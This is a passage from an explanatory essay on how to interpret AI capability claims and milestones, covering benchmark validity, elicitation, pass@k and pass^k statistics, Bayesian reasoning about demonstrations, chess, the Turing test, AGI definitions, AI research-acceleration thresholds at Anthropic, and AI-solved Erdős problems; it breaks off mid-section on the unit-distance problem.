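# Setting and Interpreting Milestones for AI Capability, from Open Problems to Everyday Competence

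## What a demonstration must show to support a claim about capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove theorems, write software, answer exam questions and drive cars. Many are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, or agents, which are language models that can use tools and are allowed to act over many steps. People judge how capable these systems are from very different kinds of evidence. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Observers watch for capability milestones, named achievements such as beating a chess champion or proving a famous conjecture, and take them as signs that AI has reached a given level. Employers test systems on paid work, and operators record errors and accidents in daily use.

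A single striking success can establish that a system has a capability, but it reveals almost nothing about the system's reliability. A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, including its budget, its tools and any human help. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does those things, and how bad its failures are.

### From an ability to a claim

Nobody can observe reasoning or coding ability directly, so a tester has to build a substitute. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes this as a chain in which the tester starts with a phenomenon (the abstract ability of interest), picks a task to stand in for it, scores the task with a metric, and then makes a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical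 reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. The claim is whatever somebody then asserts about how well the model reasons.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the concept in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which also cannot be observed directly. For GSM8K, the link between score and ability can fail in several ways. A wrong answer may come from misreading the story, faulty logic or an arithmetic slip, which are different weaknesses. A right answer may come from contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants of them in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues point to significant drops in score on fresh questions of the same kind. They still judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure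 of grade-school mathematics, but they have doubts when readers extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", a broader claim that needs additional evidence.

A test should also cover the important parts of the ability (content validity) and resemble the setting in which people will rely on it (ecological validity). The AIME, an American school contest, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that success there would not predict success with larger numbers. Scores should agree with those from other tests of the same ability and differ from those from tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied that check to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Model rankings on benchmarks with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks that shared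 a label. This may be because strong models are strong at everything, but even then a high "reasoning" score would be poor evidence about reasoning in particular.

### The blanks in "AI can do X"

Even when a test is valid, a claim based on it is incomplete unless it states the conditions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) illustrates this in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* with a mock conjecture made up largely of placeholders. It predicts that some tools, at some expense and under some human supervision, will manage some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some standard of quality. The conjecture is close to trivial if each "some" is filled in generously, but it would upset the whole profession if each is filled in strictly. Two people can therefore argue over whether AI can do research mathematics while one pictures an expensive search under expert guidance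 and the other a free chatbot.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, provides a real example. In 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), a commentary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the problems and the proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, on what the organisers could not validate. Together, these articles partly fill in Tao's blanks.

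| Blank | What outsiders could fill in |
|---|---|
| Tool | One experimental language model from each company |
| Tasks | Five problems from one contest, all of easy to medium difficulty by IMO standards |
| Success rate | A single submission from each model; no confirmation that the results would repeat |
| Quality | Proofs without a logical gap |
| Supervision | No confirmation of whether humans took part |
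| Expense | No confirmation of how much computing the models used |

The gaps in the table keep readers from knowing whether somebody else could get the same result next week and how much it would cost, but they give no reason to doubt the proofs. Tao finds such gaps throughout the public evidence on AI in mathematics, along with reporting bias, the distortion that arises when people announce successes but not failures.

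### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, say that a model can do something, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If Kevin misjudges a vase in a badly lit room, the mistake does not prove that he lacks the skill, because the poor light may have caused it. Performance also depends on circumstances that have little to do with competence.

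A clean success shows that a system can do a task under the conditions tested, but a failure may show only that the tester did not get the best out of the system. Researchers use the word elicitation for the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and budget. Much of that effort goes into the harness, the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

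The 2025 olympiad problems show how much elicitation can matter. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had publicly available models write 32 solutions to each problem and select their own best one for human grading. Grok-4 scored 21.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a harness in which the same three models drafted a solution, improved it, checked it step by step, repaired the errors and checked it again. The harness accepted a solution only after it had passed five checks. It solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. Someone who had read only the MathArena scores could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that these models were unable to write most olympiad proofs. Huang and Yang ran the procedure "some number of times" without giving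 the number, so their result shows what the models could achieve but not how much computation that took.

Published research often rests on weak elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by roughly 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on a composite capability index. About 52.5% of abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. The lag was about a third as large in the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score, so part of the overall lag may come from guessed test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor also caution that a stronger model might have failed the same tests. Their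 audit is a reason to doubt general claims that "AI can't do X", but it is not evidence that AI can.

A model may also fail an item because of an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a fault in the program that reads its answer. For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis. *Position* (2025) cites several studies in which rewording a prompt or reordering the answer options changed the results.

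Failure can still be useful evidence about what a model cannot do. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adopts the philosopher Deborah Mayo's notion of severe testing, under which a claim gains credibility when it survives a test that would probably have exposed a flaw. By this standard, a model's failures are strong evidence that it *cannot* do something only after testers have tried good prompts, suitable tools and an ample budget, and have fixed trivial faults.

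Successes need the same scrutiny. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has seen them all before with their labels, or because the forgeries happen to be the ones in poor condition. Harding and Sharadin give a similar example for language models, in which a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

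When a person does one thing impressively, we can usually guess at their related skills, because human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, but AI abilities may not. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities with subhuman ones, sometimes within a single domain. If a system wins a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad and then makes a serious mistake in a set of accounts, each result is therefore only weak evidence about its ability at the other task.

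### Many attempts and many steps

Suppose an agent repairs a certain kind of software bug on 30% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a success rate of p. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k. With eight attempts, pass@8 is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%, while pass^8 is 0.3^8, or less than 0.01%. Both figures are correct, so a company could use the first to advertise the agent and a critic could use the second to dismiss it.

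Which figure is useful depends on whether someone can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one. If software has a thorough set of automatic tests, its owner can run the agent eight times, keep a repair that works and discard the rest. This approach doesn't work for an agent that changes hotel bookings, because each bad attempt has already altered a customer's record.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats pass@k at large k as a test of whether a model can produce a correct answer at all. This is reasonable, but k needs a limit. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and emits random fragments of text. Given enough attempts, it would produce any proof, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. Pass@k also describes only repeated sampling from the current model. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent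 Reliability* (2026) points out, it neither predicts nor bounds what further training would achieve.

In practice testers run each task n times and consider every possible group of k runs. The share of groups with at least one success estimates pass@k. The share in which every run succeeded estimates pass^k, and *WRIT* (2026) gives it as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Testers then average over tasks, so the result depends on how successes are spread across tasks, which the invented example does not show. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. If every task had carried the same 66.5% chance, pass^20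 would have been about 0.03%. The model was evidently dependable on nearly half the tasks and failed often or always on the others. Kimi-K3's success rate was 57.4%, about 9 percentage points lower, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 17.6% of tasks, about 30 points lower.

Errors also compound over long jobs. A hypothetical agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes would complete a twenty-step job about 36% of the time (0.95^20). To finish 95% of such jobs, it would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes do better than this, so single-step accuracy cannot replace a test of the whole job.

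### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company tries an agent on n refund requests and sees no errors. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about that level. This is the "rule of three", which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) traces to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 20 refunds without an error, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, or one in seven. Showing that the agent is 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000 clean trials. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact counts as 29, 299 and 2,995 for failure rates below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A single failure raises the last requirement to about 4,700 trials.

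Many existing tests are too small to support claims this strong. One example is AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that testers use to check whether a model will produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in a thousand times would have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Three thousand near-copies of one easy refund may provide little more evidence than a single trial. The company must also count every trial it ran, including the batch it abandoned after poor early results. The rule gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, so twenty clean refunds are consistent with a rate of 14% or of one in a million.

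### How far one result should move belief

Most milestones are single events, not long series of trials. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what an observer can conclude from one event. Suppose a laboratory announces that its system has proved a theorem of a kind that no system had proved before. An observer starts with a 20% belief that the system has the general ability, and estimates that a system with the ability would produce such a demonstration half the time. Luck, a leaked solution or unacknowledged human help could also produce one.

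If the ability is present in 200 of 1,000 such situations and the system then succeeds half the time, those 200 yield 100 demonstrations. If luck, leakage or help would produce a demonstration in 5% of the other 800, those yield 40 false ones, and a demonstration should raise belief that the ability is present from 20% to 100/140, or about 71%. If tighter controls cut the false rate to 0.5%, the 800 yield only 4 false demonstrations, and belief rises to 100/104, or about 96%. Doubling the system's chance of success when it has the ability, from 50% to 100%, would help much less, raising belief to about 83% if the false rate stayed at 5%.

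*Phantom Evidence* (2026) expresses the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio is 10 with the looser controls and 100 with the tighter ones. It also warns against counting successes as independent when they share a model, a shortcut or a source of contamination. A second demonstration with a ratio of 10 would raise the observer's confidence in the claim from 71% to 96% if it were independent, but would add almost nothing if it drew on the same leaked material.

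Undisclosed attempts weaken the evidence in a similar way. Suppose the laboratory made 20 independent attempts and announced only the one that worked. If a system without the ability has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed on each attempt, it would produce at least one apparent success 64% of the time. The observer's belief that the system has the ability should then rise only from 20% to about 28%.

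By the same calculation, a failed demonstration can be weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. If the first demonstration had failed, again with a 5% false-positive rate, belief that the system was capable would have dropped from 20% to about 12%, because a capable system would fail half the time. With elicitation good enough to bring out the ability 95% of the time, the same failure would have cut that belief to about 1%.

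Epoch AI argued that AI's medals at the 2025 math olympiad showed little about progress, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. A Google model had solved a harder one in May. No system solved the sixth problem, which was far harder than the rest. A newly capable model and a slightly improved one would probably have scored the same, so the likelihood ratio for a new capability is near 1. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, since each model had only one submission and made no logical errors. For anyone who did not already know that AI could solve such problems, the medals were strong evidence that it could.

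### Possibility, typical performance and unsupervised use

The evidence needed depends on the claim. One success is enough to show that a system can do a task at all, provided the tester has ruled out leakage and hidden help and has reported the number of attempts and the cost. A low average score elsewhere does not refute that claim. A claim about typical performance needs a representative sample of tasks, ordinary settings and a count of every run. The natural measure for it is pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. Construct validity is then the main concern, because the claim extends to tasks outside the test.

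A claim that a system is fit for unsupervised use requires the strongest evidence. Pass@k is irrelevant because nobody is there to discard bad attempts, so the evidence should be pass^k and long records under the conditions of use. The record must also be stronger where a failure would do more harm. A failure rate of one in a thousand might be excellent for sorting email but intolerable for moving money.

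Dangerous abilities, unlike others, are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Harding and Sharadin note that with a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if there is any situation at all in which the model does it. What matters then is whether the model can do it at all, and a critic can show that with one clean example. A developer who denies this has to argue from the model's failures to do it, which are persuasive only if the testers tried as hard as a determined misuser would.

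## Milestones named in advance, from chess to general intelligence

People who name a milestone before any system has reached it usually predict both when a machine will reach it and what else will be true of that machine. The second prediction connects the milestone to a general claim about capability. It amounts to a guess about how often a system without the general ability would reach the milestone anyway. Several of these guesses are now old enough to check.

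### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, published *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*. They wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that someone might instead find a device that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg, one that played excellent chess without explaining anything about how people think, but they saw no such device in sight. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

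In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program able to do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue, a machine that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Its special-purpose chips examined more than 100 million positions a second, and a scoring function with thousands of features rated the positions at the end of each line of play. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

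Six games are thin evidence about whether Deep Blue was the stronger player, and IBM retired it without a rematch. But one match was enough to refute Hofstadter's prediction, because a chess-only program had beaten the best player in the world. Hofstadter had already changed his position. In February 1996, just after Kasparov won an earlier match against Deep Blue but lost one game, Hofstadter told the New York Times that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess". Newell, Shaw and Simon had seen no way for a machine to play strong chess without broader intelligence, but Deep Blue did it. Their expectation was reasonable for its time, since every strong chess player they knew of was a person with many other abilities, and nobody could measure how well a machine without those abilities might play until someone built one.

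### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and then decide which is the person. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. To meet that prediction, a machine would have to fool interrogators at least 30% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then named the human. The language models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B played both with and without a detailed persona. The baselines were GPT-4o, an older model, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table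 covers 1,023 games and gives each system's win rate, the share of its games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
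| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine usually counts as passing the Turing test if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human. Careless interrogators would produce the same result, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators identified the human against ELIZA about three times in four, so they were not just guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona exceeded the usual criterion because interrogators chose it over a real person in nearly three games out of four. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 pass Turing's 30% mark even without the persona.

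Jones and Bergen used a persona as a form of elicitation, prompting the model to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, writes a few words at a time and does not know much about the world. GPT-4.5's win rate was twice as high with the persona as without it. They chose the persona after a pilot with five prompts and seven models, then ran the experiment on new games, so the selection should not have inflated the win rates.

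The instruction to know less fits Jones and Bergen's conclusion that the test measures humanlikeness, with intelligence only one part of it. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they wrote something strange or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, and ignorance was among the better signs that a witness was human. The result is good evidence that a model can stand in for a stranger in a short text chat, which matters a great deal for fraud. Jones and Bergen did not test longer conversations, expert interrogators or interrogators with money at stake.

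A later test in Finnish shows how easily a small study can produce a pass. In the 36 completed games in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The correct share minus the incorrect share was 0.03, close to the zero expected from guessing. But with so few games, the 95% interval extends up to about 0.35, so the data are also compatible with judges being right twice as often as wrong.

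### Turning "general intelligence" into a score

Chess and conversation were each meant to be a proxy for general ability. More recent proposals for measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI) try to measure the breadth of a system's abilities directly. People use the term AGI for anything from a competent office assistant to a machine that outperforms every human expert.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are. Their grid has one column for narrow systems, which perform a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and another for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

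| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
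| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The grid works well for chess because Deep Blue can rate very high on it without counting as general. It is less useful for current models, which may be expert at some tasks and worse than a novice at others. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks, but Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks. Two people who weight tasks differently can place the same model at different levels.

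*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten components from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each component contributes up to 10 points out of 100. The components are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.

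GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Equal weights reward breadth and limit how much any one strength can add, so a model that already has 10 points for mathematics can't raise its score by proving more theorems. The total can still mislead because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a system could reach 90 with no long-term memory at all, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

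The score's construct validity is also uncertain, because the theory describes how abilities vary among people, and a short test that represents a broad ability in a person may represent much less in a language model. Researchers have nevertheless used the score to make checkable forecasts. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that AI was already about halfway to AGI and that ordinary research and engineering would cover most of the rest. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

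Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, published in 2026, also divides intelligence into ten abilities, including attention, learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition. It differs mainly in its scoring. Testers would give the same tasks, kept private to limit contamination, to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then place each system within the human distribution for each ability. The result is a profile, so a severe weakness stays visible. Recruiting and testing people makes this method more expensive, and the framework does not specify how low the weakest ability can be before a system stops counting as general.

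### Ordinary competence or a new theory of gravity

Two of Google DeepMind's founders set very different thresholds for AGI. Shane Legg's scale starts at "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and would follow three to six years later. By November 2026, Legg's provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 had risen to 65%. Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The system would first have to match typical human performance on a large set of tasks, and then a team would spend months looking for any ordinary cognitive task that it fails.

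Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, proposes a single, much harder task. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive a breakthrough like general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

A system that could do the thinking in most office jobs, follow a film and plan a family holiday, but never had an original scientific idea, would meet Legg's minimal standard and fail Hassabis's 1911 test, as would nearly everyone alive. A system that produced general relativity but forgot each conversation as soon as it ended would pass the 1911 test and fail Legg's standard. Hassabis would probably not be satisfied with it either, since he complained in the same remarks that current systems lack consistent generality and sometimes fail at simple mathematics. The 1911 test works best as one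 demanding part of a definition. Using it alone could repeat the mistake people made with chess, because nobody knows whether finding the theory requires general intelligence.

The test is also hard to run cleanly. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, so the training text would contain many of the ideas behind general relativity. Later knowledge can leak in through misdated scans or a modern editor's introduction. The people who write the prompts know the answer and may steer the model towards it. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1911 than is used to train a modern model, and a system might fail for lack of data.

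Small attempts have run into these problems. A University of Zurich group trained Ranke-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), on historical text, with one version that stops at 1913. It learned from about 80 billion word fragments, while leading models learn from many trillions. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, on text from before 1931 and still found traces of later events in it. Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and asked it about the experiments behind relativity and quantum theory. It occasionally produced fragments of the right ideas but no theory. Because the model was so small, its failure is little evidence of what a leading model could do with the same restriction.

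### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have begun to name milestones for their own research. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had met the first goal. The deadline was public and precise, but there is no agreed test for an "intern", and OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the goal. The success rates it has published for its agents on internal research tasks are more informative than the label "intern".

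Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a more exact threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

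In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had access to the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

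At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. That makes sense for a safety rule, because a warning is most useful before the event. But the announcement is weaker evidence of capability than Deep Blue's win, because it rests on a company's forecast rather than a result.

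The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

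The public part of the case rests mostly on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. In Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Unreleased models also matter, because someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

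Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Readers therefore have a well-informed judgement from an outside group, but they cannot retrace how METR reached it. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's own statement, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

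News reports broadened the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the limit to well-specified tasks. This limit matters because a model can improve quickly at tasks a program can grade while improving slowly at choosing good research questions. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) found substantial improvement on verifiable tasks, those whose results a tester can check quickly and mechanically, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

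Even so, a doubling would be a large effect. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons that capability grows through better methods and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays fixed, methods improve in proportion to the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply the value of that labour by 4 to 9. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10, because new ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

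That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the square root is an assumption and self-reports of this kind have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did so because of other evidence.

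### The dispute over moving goalposts

Each time a system passes a milestone, some people say that the milestone never measured intelligence. Supporters of AI progress call this moving the goalposts. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the complaint around 1970, remarking that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Since then machines have won at chess and passed for human in conversation, and each time people soon stopped treating the achievement as a sign of intelligence. Turing argued, with some force, that people credit one another with intelligence because of how they behave, so anyone who denies it to a machine that behaves the same way owes an explanation. Critics can also end up demanding more of machines than anyone asks of humans, as they would if they took failing the 1911 test as proof that a system lacked general intelligence.

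The critics reply that they have learned something. Before 1997, people could reasonably think that only a general intelligence could beat Kasparov. Deep Blue did it with fast search, so a win at chess was no longer much evidence of wider ability. Similarly, nobody accuses doctors of bad faith when they stop relying on a blood test after discovering that it often gives false positives.

The critics are right about chess because Hofstadter named the missing ability in advance. He predicted that a winning program would be able to do things other than play chess, and Deep Blue plainly couldn't. The Turing test is a closer call, because GPT-4.5 could do much more than chat, but it won by sounding like a teenager who didn't know much. The critics' reply is weakest when they say only that a system isn't really thinking and don't name a task that would show the difference. François Chollet's ARC-AGI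 puzzles, which most people find easy, are one attempt to name such tasks in advance.

Explanations of this kind have also become harder to give. Deep Blue's search worked only for chess, but a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, and it is not convincing to explain each ability by a separate trick. A critic can still answer that the training text covers all these activities, so the breadth may come from the data. The natural way to test this is to use tasks whose answers nobody has written down.

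Optimists move goalposts too. Legg has described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls this a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from how he and Legg had publicly discussed the term a year earlier. If Marcus is right, the standard dropped just as systems were getting close to it. Marcus, a sceptic, and Khoja, an optimist, both co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. They have thus endorsed the same ten-part score before any system has achieved full marks, which neither side did for chess.

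## Announced solutions to famous open problems

An open problem has no known published solution when an AI system attempts it, so the system has no answer key to memorise, whereas it may have seen an exam's questions and answers in its training data. Experts have usually tried the problem and failed, which gives a rough idea of how hard it is. Specialists can also check a proof that none of them could have found. For these reasons people have long treated famous conjectures as milestones for AI.

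Since May 2026, AI systems have settled several famous open problems, including the most famous one in mathematics. How much each announcement establishes depends on details that headlines rarely include, such as whether the problem was actually open.

### Ten problems that were not open

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post, which Bloom called "a dramatic misrepresentation" because "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

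Finding a forgotten paper is useful and can be difficult, since its author may have described the problem in different terms. The ten papers were therefore evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature well. Readers of the post wrongly took them as evidence that it could prove new theorems.

On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had got from a language model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had fully solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported using Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found old solutions to nine more.

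A problem that really is unsolved after fifty years may be one that hundreds of specialists have tried and failed to solve, or one that nobody has spent a week on. Age is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and a history of serious failed attempts is a better one. Erdős's prizes give some idea of how hard or important he thought a problem was, since he offered $10 or $25 for some solutions and thousands for others. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away many of the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones.

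### Unit distances

OpenAI's next major announcement, on 20 May 2026, concerned a problem with such a history. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Equally spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid does better with a distance whose square is a sum of two squares in several ways, such as 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Away from the edges, each grid point has 16 others at that distance, and shrinking the grid makes the distance one unit. Larger numbers can give each point more neighbours, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

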